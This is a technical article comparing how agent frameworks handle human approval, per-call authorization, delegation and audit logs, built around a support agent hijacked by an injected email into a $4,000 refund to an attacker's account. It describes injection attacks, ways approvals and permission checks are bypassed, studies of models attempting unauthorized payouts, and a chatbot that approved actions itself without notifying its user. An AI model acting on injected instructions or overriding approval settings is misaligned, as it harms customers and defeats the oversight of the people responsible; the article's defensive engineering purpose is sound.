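The middleware's two modes behave differently when the model requests several tools in one reply. Suppose the model requests a $140 refund and an email that reads "your refund is on its way". In the default batched mode, the middleware pauses before any tool runs, so the email waits too. In per-call mode, which requires version 1.4.6, each call that needs approval pauses separately and the others run right away, so the customer would get the email before the manager had decided on the refund. LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents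 and plans to make it the default in the next major release, so the shop should tell the model to wait for the refund's result before it writes to the customer.

### Which calls wait for a person

Most of the frameworks require approval only for tools that the integrator has marked. In Microsoft Agent Framework, the integrator marks a Python tool with `approval_mode="always_require"` and wraps a .NET tool in `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction`. Microsoft's tutorial shows no setting that depends on the amount of a payment. A shop could work around this by registering two tools, one that pays up to $100 without approval and one that requires approval to pay more.

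Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* uses an example close to the shop's case. The integrator wraps a `reimburse` function in `FunctionTool` and sets `require_confirmation` either to `True` or to a function that returns true for amounts above 1,000. This works in Python and Go. In TypeScript, the integrator has to write the confirmation logic inside the tool, and in Java a threshold has to be written there too. Google labels the feature experimental.

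Pydantic AI has a `requires_approval` flag for tools that always need a person's approval. If the need for approval depends on the arguments, the tool function can raise an `ApprovalRequired` exception. The integrator can also raise the exception from the tool's argument validator, which runs first and can reject a malformed call before anyone has to review it. Pydantic advises basing the decision on facts that the program can check rather than on a risk score from the model. This is good advice for the shop, because a model misled by the injected email may well rate the $4,000 correction as routine.

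Strands reverses the default once the integrator adds its `HumanInTheLoop` handler. According to Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the handler requests approval for every tool except those on an allowed list. If a developer adds a tool and forgets about approval, the agent asks for it more often than necessary, whereas in ADK or Microsoft's framework the tool runs without approval. The handler selects calls by tool name and has no setting for arguments, so the integrator has to use Strands' lower-level interrupts for a rule about amounts.

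The Claude Agent SDK also asks for approval by default. However, Anthropic confirms that a call covered by an allow rule skips `canUseTool`, so the manager would get no request. The TypeScript SDK prints a warning for some configurations that skip `canUseTool`. One is the `bypassPermissions` mode, which, according to Anthropic, approves nearly all calls before the function would run. The warning appears once, when the program sets up the query, so it's easy to miss in a busy log.

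### What the reviewer sees

Microsoft's .NET example prints only the function's name when it asks for approval. A manager would see "We require approval to execute 'issue_refund'" whether the refund was for $80 or $4,000. The request object also contains the arguments, and Microsoft's Python example prints them. The integrator has to make sure that the manager's screen shows them too.

Even with the arguments, the manager may not have enough information to decide. Strands' standard prompt shows the tool's name and its input. For the injected refund, the manager would see an amount of 4000.00 and account 20886103, but not that the customer bought an $80 kettle with card 4417. The shop has to add the order record itself. LangChain accepts a function that writes a custom description for each request, ADK has a `hint` for explanatory text, and Pydantic AI lets a tool attach metadata. The shop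 should fill these from its order database, because a summary by the model could repeat the false story from the email.

The arguments on the screen can also differ from the ones the tool receives. If the shop has a validation hook that converts euros to dollars, for example, the model might request 140 and the tool receive 152. Pydantic AI's approval request includes both the model's original arguments and `validated_args`, the values after the hook has run. Pydantic tells integrators to show the reviewer `validated_args`. But its streaming methods don't always fill in that field, and the standard prompt for AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, displays only the original arguments.

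Reviewers can sometimes do more than answer yes or no. In Google's time-off example, an employee asks for a number of days and the manager replies with the number approved. The tool takes the smaller of the two, so a typing error can't grant more than the employee requested. The same pattern would let the shop's manager refund part of an order.

### When nobody answers

If the manager never replies, the refund doesn't happen. In that narrow sense the frameworks fail closed, meaning they block an action when a check can't be completed. But the customer hears nothing, and a forgotten request can still resurface later. LangGraph waits indefinitely. In OpenAI's SDK, a program can resume a run after answering only some of the requests, but the rest stay pending and pause the run again. The guides for ADK, Strands and Microsoft Agent Framework give no time limit either.

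Long waits also cause problems for the program that hosts the agent. `canUseTool` can stay pending forever, but only while its process keeps running. For longer waits, Anthropic recommends a `PreToolUse` hook that returns `defer`, which lets the process exit and resume the session later. In June 2026, Google listed `DatabaseSessionService` and `VertexAiSessionService` as incompatible with ADK's confirmation feature. A database is the obvious place to keep a request overnight, so ADK's feature is better suited to quick confirmations than to requests that wait in a manager's queue.

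Pydantic AI makes an exception for live sessions such as voice calls. The program has to resolve each approval request during the session, and the framework refuses any tool call whose request is still unresolved. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI similarly tells integrators to refuse the action if a review times out, but they have to write the timeout themselves. In the shop, a scheduled job could load refund requests still pending after 48 hours, reject them and have the agent tell the customer that a person will follow up.

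Approval timeouts need testing. AG2, an agent framework outside this comparison, had a 30-second approval limit that never took effect, because its clock started only after the person had answered. The developers have since fixed the timeout and changed the default to no limit, so that requests wouldn't start failing whenever someone needed more than 30 seconds to read a prompt. If an integrator sets a limit, an approval that arrives after the deadline no longer lets the call run.

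The table gives the position in each framework's documentation, with its date in 2026 where the frameworks' approval guides differ in age.

| Framework | Which calls wait by default | Can it depend on arguments? | What the request contains | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain and LangGraph (November) | None until the integrator lists a tool or adds an interrupt | Yes, with `when` or ordinary code | Tool name, arguments and an optional description | Waits indefinitely |
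| OpenAI Agents SDK (June) | None until the integrator marks a tool | Yes, with a function | Agent, tool name and arguments | Stays pending |
| Google ADK (June) | None until the integrator marks a tool | Yes, with a function or code in the tool | A confirmation request, with an optional hint and reply format | No time limit given |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (April) | None until the integrator marks a tool | No such setting in the tutorial | Function name and arguments | No time limit given |
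| CrewAI | None; the integrator writes the pause in a hook | Yes, in the hook's code | Whatever the integrator's code shows | Depends on the integrator's code |
| LlamaIndex (2025 releases) | None; the integrator makes the tool wait for a reply event | Yes, in the tool's code | Whatever the integrator's code shows | Depends on the integrator's code |
| Pydantic AI (December) | None until the integrator marks a tool | Yes, with `ApprovalRequired` | Tool name, the model's arguments, usually the validated ones, and optional metadata | Stays paused; live sessions refuse the call |
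| Strands Agents (July) | None until the integrator adds the handler, then all tools not on the allowed list | Not in the handler; possible with interrupts | Tool name and input | No time limit given |
| Claude Agent SDK (November) | Calls that no rule or mode has settled | Yes, in the approval function | Tool name and input | Waits indefinitely; denies the call if there is no approval function |

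### Five hundred requests or five

If the shop's agent asks for approval only on large refunds, the manager has time to check each one carefully. Suppose the agent makes 500 tool calls a day, of which 5 are refunds above $100. At 30 seconds per request, reviewing every call would take the manager more than four hours a day, mostly spent on order lookups and routine emails. Reviewing only the five large refunds would take two and a half minutes. Even if the manager spent ten minutes on each refund, checking the order and phoning the customer, the reviews would take less than an hour.

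Fewer requests would also improve the review. A manager who has approved hundreds of harmless calls before the $4,000 refund appears will probably approve it too. A manager who sees only five requests a day, all for large sums, is much more likely to notice the strange account number.

The threshold leaves 495 calls without review. An injected request for $95 goes through, as does an email that sends another customer's order history to a stranger. The shop therefore still needs its refund hook, which checks the destination at any amount. But it could change the hook to send mismatches to the manager instead of refusing them. The customer with the closed card would then get a decision, and the manager would have a few more requests to review each day.

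Commercial agents offer little of this middle ground. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, most of them from academic papers. They also tested five products in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They found that the products tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts that the user has to answer or review by a language model that gives the user little explanation or control.

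ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. Codex had a clear switch for automatic review, off by default, but it applied to all tools in a session at once. Most troubling, the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without notifying the user, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval". The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't prevent this without blocking the tool.

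No academic proposal fully achieved the three qualities Michael and Roesner looked for: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and the commercial products mostly did better at this.

This evidence comes from the products of only two companies, and the researchers could observe closed-source software only from the outside. They relied on earlier research for the claim that people grant too much when they get too many prompts, and they did not measure how often automatic review makes mistakes. They also studied finished products, in which the vendor decides when to ask for approval. An integrator has more freedom. With OpenAI's SDK, LangChain, ADK or Pydantic AI, a deterministic, easy-to-read rule of a few lines can select the five large refunds, though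 the shop has to know its own business well enough to write it.

### Approving one action and running another

An approval protects the shop only if the tool runs exactly the call the manager approved. Some agent products have failed to ensure this, and several framework features make the mistake possible.

A single approval can also cover later calls. In OpenAI's SDK, the program can approve an item with `alwaysApprove`, which also approves every later call to the same tool in that run. Strands has an optional trust mode that does the same for a session. If a manager trusts `issue_refund` after seeing a $140 refund, a later $4,000 refund in the same conversation needs no approval. People may also relax such settings over time. In Strands, the integrator can make a tool always prompt for approval by listing it with an exclamation mark, as in `"!issue_refund"`.

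LangChain's middleware runs the `when` function again when the agent resumes. `over_100` is safe because it depends only on the amount. But suppose it read the limit from the shop's settings, and a colleague raised the limit from $100 to $5,000 while the injected refund was waiting. If the manager then rejected the refund, the function would return `False` when the agent resumed, and LangChain would ignore the rejection and run the tool. Pydantic AI has a related weakness because it validates the arguments again after approval, so a hook that reads an exchange rate could produce a different amount from the one the manager saw.

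A person's decision can also reach the wrong call. LangChain's batched mode matches decisions to calls by order, so an interface that sorts the requests, for example by amount, has to restore the original order before it replies. LangChain's per-call mode avoids this by giving each request an ID. ADK and Pydantic AI also match decisions by ID.

In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter design. They start by observing that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved. Before agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub typically also held the credential that merged it. Now an agent's program may hold that credential while a person reviews the change on another screen, so the program can merge the change without that person's approval.

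In their design, only a small separate component, the commit adapter, holds the credential. For the shop, this means that the agent's program would no longer have the key to the payment provider. When the manager approves a refund, the system writes a record to a ledger that accepts additions but no changes. The record contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data changes. The shop could compute it as

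*h* = *H*(order, amount, destination).

Before paying, the adapter computes the hash again from the refund it is about to send and compares it with *h*. If the amount has changed from $140 to $152, the hashes differ and the adapter does not send the refund. If the manager edits the refund, the record contains hashes of the original request, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

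The adapter checks three more conditions. The agent must have reached the payment by a route that included the required approval. The decision must rest on the version of the shop's policy and the ledger contents that the system fixed at the start of the transaction. If the system reuses an earlier decision, the new case must match the old one, the earlier reviewer's authority must still be valid, and the system must write a new record. If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the payment. None of the agent products and workflow systems that Bindschaedler and colleagues compared met all four conditions without extra work, but their comparison did not include the frameworks discussed here.

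The evidence for the design is still thin. The researchers tested the route check on 999 artificial workflows, and it made no errors. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions on code changes, translations and writing suggestions, and the hashes matched wherever the data included the approved item. They did not attack the adapter or compare the design with an approval system in use. A matching hash also doesn't show that the manager made a good decision. But the central check is simple enough to use without the rest of the design. The shop could store *h* with each approval and have `issue_refund` compare it immediately before paying, though an agent that still holds the payment key could bypass the check.

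A long wait can also make an accurate approval out of date. Another employee might refund the mixer by phone while the request sits in the queue. The hash would still match, and the customer would be refunded twice. LangChain advises integrators to reread prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before the action runs. For the shop, that means checking the remaining refundable amount as well as the hash.

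Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested a rule that let short, apparently low-risk passages of translation skip review if automatic checks found no problem. The rule avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but in about 63% of those cases the human reviewer had originally made changes. Many of the changes may have been stylistic, so this isn't an error rate. Still, the people who wrote the rule had thought these passages were safe. Before the shop stops asking its managers about refunds under $100, it should check how often they have rejected or changed those refunds.

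## Permission scoping: which tools, and which calls

If a manager reviews five refunds out of an agent's 500 calls a day, rules have to determine which of the other 495 calls are allowed. Developers use the term "permission scoping" for four such controls, which stop different things.

| Control | What it limits | Effect on the $4,000 refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gating | Which tools the agent can request | Stops it only if the agent has no `issue_refund`, in which case the $80 refund can't happen either |
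| Per-call authorization | Whether one call may run with its actual argument values | Stops it if the rule compares the destination or amount with the order |
| Credential scope | What the payment provider lets the shop's key do | Stops it if the key can't pay new accounts; a key with broad payment rights sends the money |
| Isolation | Which files, programs and network addresses the agent's process can reach | Lets it through, because the process has to reach the payment provider |

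The outside service enforces credential scope, so the limit still holds if a bug in the shop's program skips every hook. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* gives the example of a tool that can't write to a resource, whatever the model outputs, because its access is read-only. But most credentials are coarse, and Google warns that the standard permission sets in OAuth, a common system for delegating access, are often broader than the agent needs.

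Isolation deals with other attacks. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a support agent that writes and runs small Python scripts. An attacker with a $149 order demands a $10,000 refund and asks the agent to print the host computer's environment variables, which often contain secret keys. A sandbox without network access keeps the script away from the host and stops it from sending anything out. The refund request goes through a separate check.

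Saboo and Dong also have each agent sign its database writes with its own key. The signature shows which agent requested a refund, but a misled agent's signature on a $10,000 refund request would be just as valid. Authentication establishes who is making a request, so it cannot replace authorization, which determines whether the request is allowed. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that agents need both.

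### The confused deputy

The injected refund is a case of the confused deputy, a privileged program that someone induces to misuse its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler that could write debugging output to any file the user named. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination, and the compiler overwrote the records.

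The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. Hardy found the obvious fixes unsatisfactory because banning writes to the billing file by name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there.

The shop's agent has the same problem. It pays refunds with the shop's authority, to a destination it may have taken from a stranger's email.

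*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an authenticated user gets the agent to reach something the agent is allowed to access but the user is not. A customer who asks a shop's agent for someone else's order history would fit. The shop could prevent this by having the agent look up orders with the customer's own permissions. This doesn't help if an attacker has planted text in an honest customer's conversation, because the customer's permissions may be enough to do harm, such as by changing a delivery address.

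Hardy's own remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. (In "capability gating," the word more loosely means any tool an agent has.) A user would give the compiler a capability for an output file instead of a file name, so typing the name of the billing file would have no effect.

The shop can do something similar with ordinary code. When a ticket opens, its program could create a refund tool already tied to that order's payment record, with `amount` as the only argument. The model then can't direct the refund to account 20886103. In 2024, LangChain's *How to pass run time values to a tool* similarly told developers to set the user's ID in the application, because letting the model choose it may be a security risk. The customer with the closed card would need another way to get the refund, such as asking the manager.

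### What the frameworks check by default

The most direct evidence on defaults is *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026), a source-code audit of LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic examined a fixed version of each code base, so that others can inspect the same lines. He checked whether the software compares a tool call's actual argument values with a policy before the tool acts, and blocks the call if it can't complete the comparison. Checks that relied on a model's judgment didn't count.

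All three frameworks limit which tools the agent can use, but none makes this comparison by default. LangGraph's `ToolNode` looks up the requested name among the registered tools and runs the matching tool. LlamaIndex's multi-agent workflow (version 0.14.23) does the same and passes on the arguments the model supplied. If no registered tool has that name, the model receives a "not found" result, and no security alert is sent.

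The Stripe toolkit is the most worrying case because it handles payments. An integrator can restrict it to certain actions and give it a key with limited rights. Within those limits, it sends Stripe the amount, customer and payment that the model specifies.

Mellafe Zuvic also tested the default path, using real LangChain tools connected to a fake merchant account. A scripted tool call changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain executed it. A companion test in LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the calls were scripted, these tests show how the frameworks handle a bad request but not how often a model makes one.

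Mellafe Zuvic reports a separate test of 27 models in a sandbox. Twelve cheaper models, the kind a business might use for high-volume work, attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. Both groups included models with unusually high rates. One author wrote all the attack texts, and the models date from June 2026 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

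Mellafe Zuvic did the audit alone and also built the remedy it recommends. The audit covers only three stacks, and one of them, the Stripe toolkit, is not among the frameworks compared here. It concerns defaults, so it doesn't count LangChain's `wrap_tool_call`, which integrators can use to write the missing check themselves. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and reports no specific vulnerability in any product. Stripe's remote MCP server may have checks that don't appear in Stripe's public code.

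Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a second audit, *Delegation Without Trust*. They ran LangGraph 1.2.10 with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, an older Microsoft framework. They found no built-in authorization in any of the three, so a hijacked agent's calls run even when they have nothing to do with its task. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap, but their finding is easy to check against the code.

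### ScopeGate and the two refunds

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, an open-source check that could run in any hook that can refuse a call. The operator (here, the shop) writes a policy, and ScopeGate denies every call the policy doesn't clearly allow.

Suppose the shop's program creates a policy from its payment records when a ticket opens. For this order, `issue_refund` may pay only card 4417, up to $80. ScopeGate then checks the two refunds as follows:

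1. **Does the policy list the tool?** It lists `issue_refund`, so both refunds continue. A tool missing from the policy would stop here.
2. **Is the destination on the verified list?** Card 4417 is. Account 20886103 isn't, so ScopeGate denies the $4,000 refund and the payment provider never receives it.
3. **Is the amount a finite number between zero and the ceiling?** The $80 refund passes. The $4,000 refund would fail here even if the attacker had named card 4417.
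4. **Does the request have an idempotency key?** This is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and act only once. The shop's program supplies the key, so the model can't invent one. Without it, ScopeGate denies the refund.
5. **Has the call passed every check?** The $80 refund has, so it runs. An error in any of the checks counts as a denial.

An early prototype checked whether the amount was too large, so it accepted the special value "not a number", which computers never treat as larger than anything. Mellafe Zuvic found the mistake in testing, and the check now accepts an amount only if it is shown to be in range.

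ScopeGate's algorithm checks only the arguments that the policy restricts. If the shop allows `send_email` but forgets to restrict the recipient, an injected instruction can make the agent email an order history to a stranger. The algorithm also applies the refund ceiling to each call separately, so several refunds with different idempotency keys can each pass while their total exceeds the price of the kettle. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization, consider limits on such totals one of the main unsolved problems.

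In testing, ScopeGate denied all 48 prepared unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic then let a model attack it for 40 rounds and gave the model the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized calls the model produced and allowed 2 harmless ones. The other 9 requests were malformed. In a simulated payment agent, another model tried to make an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate denied every one.

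It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. Ten calls are too few to show how often it would refuse honest customers. A check that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still have about an 11% chance of allowing all ten.

### Keeping the policy away from the model

ScopeGate protects the shop only if injected text can't change the policy. The email can make the model put the attacker's account, 20886103, in a refund request, but it can't add the account to the verified list, because the shop's program took the list from its own records. If the model wrote the list, the same email could make it add the account there too, and ScopeGate would approve the payment.

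Mellafe Zuvic applies this rule at every stage. The policy must stay fixed during a conversation, and no model may write any part of it, even as a draft before deployment. The ban on drafts seems too strict if a person reviews them, since the model hasn't read any customer's email at that point.

Other researchers give models a larger role. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent as a system in which a model drafts and updates the rules, ordinary code applies them to each call, and any change that widens the agent's permissions needs approval. *MetaPermit* (2026) uses a model to infer attributes for access-control decisions. In *ToolFence* (2026), a model judges each call and its arguments against the user's request and is instructed to deny the call if the model is uncertain.

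With such designs, the integrator doesn't have to anticipate every legitimate request. But in the shop, the "user's request" is the customer's email. A judge that treated the whole email as the source of authority would compare the $4,000 refund with the paragraph containing the demand for it. To prevent this, the shop would have to give the judge the order record and a narrower statement of the task, and at that point a simple comparison of account numbers is more reliable.

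### Tool lists, argument rules and credentials

All of these frameworks let an integrator give each agent its own list of tools. Some also let the list vary by user. LangChain can base the list on whether a user has logged in and what permissions they have. OpenAI's SDK has an `is_enabled` option, and an example in Tessl's published copy of the reference uses it to show a tool only to premium customers. Pydantic's *Toolsets* describes groups of tools that the integrator can filter while the agent runs.

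Hiding a tool from the model may not remove it from the program. An answer to *Are dynamic tool lists allowed when using create_agent?* on LangChain's forum distinguishes the tools the model can see from those the graph can execute. It recommends registering all known tools in advance and filtering which ones the model sees. A hidden `issue_refund` would therefore still be registered and might run if the model requested it by name. For a payment tool, the shop should check permission again before running the call.

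| Framework | How the integrator limits tools | Where an argument rule can go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain and LangGraph | List for each agent, with filters for the user or stage of the conversation | `wrap_tool_call` or a `ToolNode` wrapper |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | List for each agent, with `is_enabled` | Tool guardrail |
| Google ADK | List for each agent | Callback, plugin, or a policy that the tool reads |
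| Microsoft Agent Framework | List for each agent | Function middleware |
| CrewAI | List for each agent | `PRE_TOOL_CALL` hook |
| LlamaIndex | List for each agent | Inside the tool function |
| Pydantic AI | Toolsets, with filters | Argument validator or toolset wrapper |
| Strands Agents | List for each agent | `BeforeToolCallEvent` hook |
| Claude Agent SDK | Deny rules that hide a tool | `PreToolUse` hook, or allow and deny rules with patterns |

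Google's guide has a good example of an argument rule inside a tool. The developer stores a policy in the tool's context, which the model can't set, and a database tool reads the policy to check which tables the agent may query. If the developer forgets to set the policy, the Python version rejects any query that uses a table. A second rule should restrict the agent to reading data, but the Java version mistakenly enforces it only when the developer has switched it off.

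Saboo and Dong's refund demonstration also needs changes before real use. Its rule blocks an update to the orders table unless the query text contains "149.00", the value of the demonstration's only order. A real shop has to look up the value of each order.

The Claude Agent SDK comes closest to a ready-made rule language. An integrator can allow shell commands that match a pattern, or block edits in a directory called `/secrets`. Its option names can be misleading. Listing a tool in `allowed_tools` approves its calls in advance but doesn't remove the other tools. A rule written as `Write(path)` has no effect, because path rules for all file-writing tools must use `Edit(path)`. Anthropic also notes that a script can open and write to files in `/secrets` even if a rule blocks edits there, so it points integrators to a sandbox if they need stronger protection.

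ADK offers two ways to handle credentials. With agent authentication, tools use the agent's own account, which Google considers suitable when all users have the same level of access. Because every user's actions reach the outside system under that one account, the tool has to log which user was behind each action. With user authentication, tools use a token from the user, so the agent can do only what that user could do directly.

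The shop needs both customer credentials and per-call rules. A customer's own login is the right credential for reading orders, because it can't open anyone else's orders. But no customer has permission to issue refunds, so `issue_refund` has to use the shop's account, and only a per-call rule can check whether the payment is right.

In LangChain, tools can read user IDs and keys from the runtime context. On LangChain's Agent Server they can also read the authenticated user, but this is missing when the agent runs elsewhere, such as on a developer's laptop. LangChain documents this difference, but it is easy to mishandle. If a developer writes code that skips the permission check when there is no user, so that local tests work, that code will also skip the check in any deployment outside Agent Server.

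### Permissions for sub-agents

Under capability gating, only the shop's billing agent can call `issue_refund`, but the injected email can get around this by persuading the front-desk agent to pass the request on to the billing agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as another form of the confused deputy, in which the receiving agent assumes the request has already been approved.

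Dantuluri and Sundi found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen don't narrow an agent's authority when it delegates a task. MCP's authorization standard ties each access token to one server so that other servers can't reuse it, but the standard has no rule for reducing permissions as agents delegate work.

In PraisonAI, a framework outside this comparison, an agent that received a handoff used to keep all its tools. By default, it now keeps only those the sending agent also has, though integrators can restore the old behaviour with one line. The new default stops the front-desk agent from using `issue_refund` through the billing agent, but it also prevents the billing agent from paying any refund that starts at the front desk. PraisonAI recommends adding the missing tool to the sending agent. In the shop, that would give `issue_refund` to the front-desk agent, which reads strangers' emails.

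It would be better for the shop's program to give the front-desk agent permission only to request one refund, for this order, to card 4417, up to $80. That agent could pass the permission to the billing agent but couldn't enlarge it. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that works this way. In 2,000 simulated cases with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The difference is mostly due to the small tasks in the simulation, and the researchers tested the broker without a live model and without integrating it into a framework.

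In the Claude Agent SDK, a developer can't give a sub-agent the `bypassPermissions` mode unless the main session already uses it. But if it does, every sub-agent inherits the mode, and Anthropic warns that this amounts to full system access.

Withdrawing permission can be just as difficult. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that sub-agents may keep running after their supervisor stops, and that a change in permissions during a long task has to interrupt the agents already working. ScopeGate's policy is fixed, so a shop that suspended refunds at noon would have to end the open conversations or add a separate check for the suspension.

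### Rules on a server or permissions in a token

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses attribute-based access control, which decides each request based on facts about the requester, the action and the circumstances. An integrator adds about ten lines of code to an agent, which then sends every tool call to a central server. The server's rules can use the agent's role, the tool, the arguments and earlier calls in the session. For example, a rule could block email to an outside address after the agent has read a customer's order history, which isn't possible when each call is checked in isolation.

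AgentGuard has adapters for LangChain and OpenAI's SDK, and the server can pass unclear cases to a model or a person. But Luo and colleagues report no attack tests, and they leave protection for groups of agents to future work.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, follow Hardy's approach instead. Their agent has no standing permission to use a tool. It requests a signed token for each action, and a gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. In their sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once. An agent may pass a token on only if

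*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*.

Here *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls allowed, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further times agents may pass the token on. The marked letters describe the new token. A sub-agent can therefore receive only the same permission or a smaller one.

Before AgentCap issues a token, it checks where the important arguments came from. The integrator labels sources as trusted or untrusted, and AgentCap rejects a payment recipient that appears only in untrusted text. It normally treats the task instruction as trusted. If the shop's program passed the customer's email along as the task, account 20886103 would count as a trusted recipient, so the shop would have to label the email as untrusted data.

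Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with injected attacks. The share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used arguments or data fields that the policy hadn't marked. Others were meant only to change the model's text, which a check on tools can't prevent.

The protection also blocked some legitimate work. Without any attack, the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the drops were 11.7 and 5.9 points. Progent, with rules that GPT-4o generated for each task, completed 68% of AgentDojo tasks compared with AgentCap's 78%, because its rules often rejected unanticipated arguments.

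These results come from single runs, and the researchers knew the tools and legitimate tasks when they wrote AgentCap's policies. A shop's customers will make requests that no policy writer has seen, so its losses could be higher.

AgentCap checks many of the same facts as an attribute rule before it issues a token. The practical difference is that the token then carries a limited permission from one agent to the next. A central set of rules is probably simpler for a shop with one agent, but tokens become more useful when several agents share the work.

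### Whose job is the policy?

A framework's maintainers can reasonably object that they can't know these rules when they write a general library. LangChain has no data on the kettle's price, and a hospital needs different rules from a shop. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks they examined is presented as an authorization system.

But a library can detect that a rule is missing. It could require the integrator to label each tool as reading or changing something, and refuse to run the second kind without a policy. In a hypothetical interface, registration might look like this:

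```python
agent = Agent(tools=[
    Tool(lookup_order, effect="read"),
    Tool(issue_refund, effect="write", policy=refund_policy),
])
```

Without `refund_policy`, the agent would fail to start. The shop would still have to write the rule, but it would find out during development if the rule was missing. The Claude Agent SDK already works somewhat like this, since its default mode denies calls that need approval and don't have it. Google's database example also refuses queries when it has no list of permitted tables.

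This requirement would make frameworks harder to use. Beginners, who can now connect a weather function by adding it to a list, would first have to learn about labels. Existing agents would stop working after an upgrade unless maintainers introduced the change gradually. Some developers would write `policy=allow_all` just to get rid of the error. That line wouldn't protect anyone by itself, but a colleague could find it with a text search, which isn't possible with a forgotten hook.

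Labelling tools by whether they change anything would also need care. `lookup_order` changes nothing, yet it can reveal a customer's address to a stranger. For an MCP tool, the label may come from the company that runs the server, and that company could be careless or dishonest. A cautious default would be to treat outside tools as capable of changing things until the integrator decides otherwise.

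Permission checks add little computing time. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker takes about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision, and each step in AgentCap takes less than a thousandth of a second, far less than a model call takes. The larger burden is the staff time needed to write the rules, keep them current and deal with customers whose requests are wrongly blocked. That work is hard to justify for a weather lookup, but it seems worthwhile for tools that pay money, delete records or send messages, because a missing rule would stop the agent during testing rather than be discovered after a $4,000 payment.

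## Audit logs and traces

If the shop's refund rule had been missing and the $4,000 had gone to account 20886103, an accountant might find the payment the next morning and ask who authorized it. The payment provider would know only that the request came with the shop's key. Any fuller answer would depend on what the agent's own program had recorded at the time.

### Traces, operational logs and audit logs

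A trace is the developer's record of a run. It consists of spans, which are timed entries for steps such as a model call or a tool call. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* recommends using traces to work out what happened in a run and to collect examples for evaluating the agent.

An operational log records errors, warnings and restarts for the people who keep the service running. OpenAI's SDK writes such messages through Python's standard logging system, separately from its traces. The SDK attaches no handler to them by default, so the application's settings determine where they go.

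An audit log is for someone who may not trust the shop's developers, such as an accountant, a regulator or a customer with a complaint, and who may not ask for it until months later.

Developers can lose one trace in a hundred and still find out which tool is slow. OpenAI's *Tracing module* accordingly tells developers who write trace processors, the components that collect and forward traces, to avoid blocking for long and to handle errors without disrupting the agent. That is sensible for a debugging aid, which shouldn't delay a customer's refund. But a shop that keeps an audit log of payments may reasonably want no money to leave until the log entry is safely stored.

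### The record of a $4,000 refund

Suppose `check_refund` is in place and refuses the payment. The table compares the audit log entry this refusal should produce with the contents of a tool-call span in OpenAI's SDK. The ticket, customer and version numbers are invented.

| What the accountant needs | Audit record | Tool-call span |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07:22 UTC | Start and end times |
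| Agent and conversation | Billing agent, ticket 5512 | Trace ID and parent span |
| Authority | The shop's refund account, for a ticket opened by customer 3107 | No field; the integrator can add metadata to the trace |
| Exact request | `issue_refund`, 4000.00, account 20886103 | Tool name and input, unless the integrator excludes sensitive data |
| Rule applied | Refund rule, version 12 | No field; a guardrail has its own span, with a name and whether it triggered |
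| Facts the rule used | Paid with card 4417, $80 refundable | No field |
| Approver | None; the rule refused the call first | No field |
| Decision | Refused | No field |
| Result | No request sent to the payment provider | Output |
| Retention | Delete after 3 December 2033 | No field |
| Protection against changes | Hash of the previous entry, and a signature | No field |

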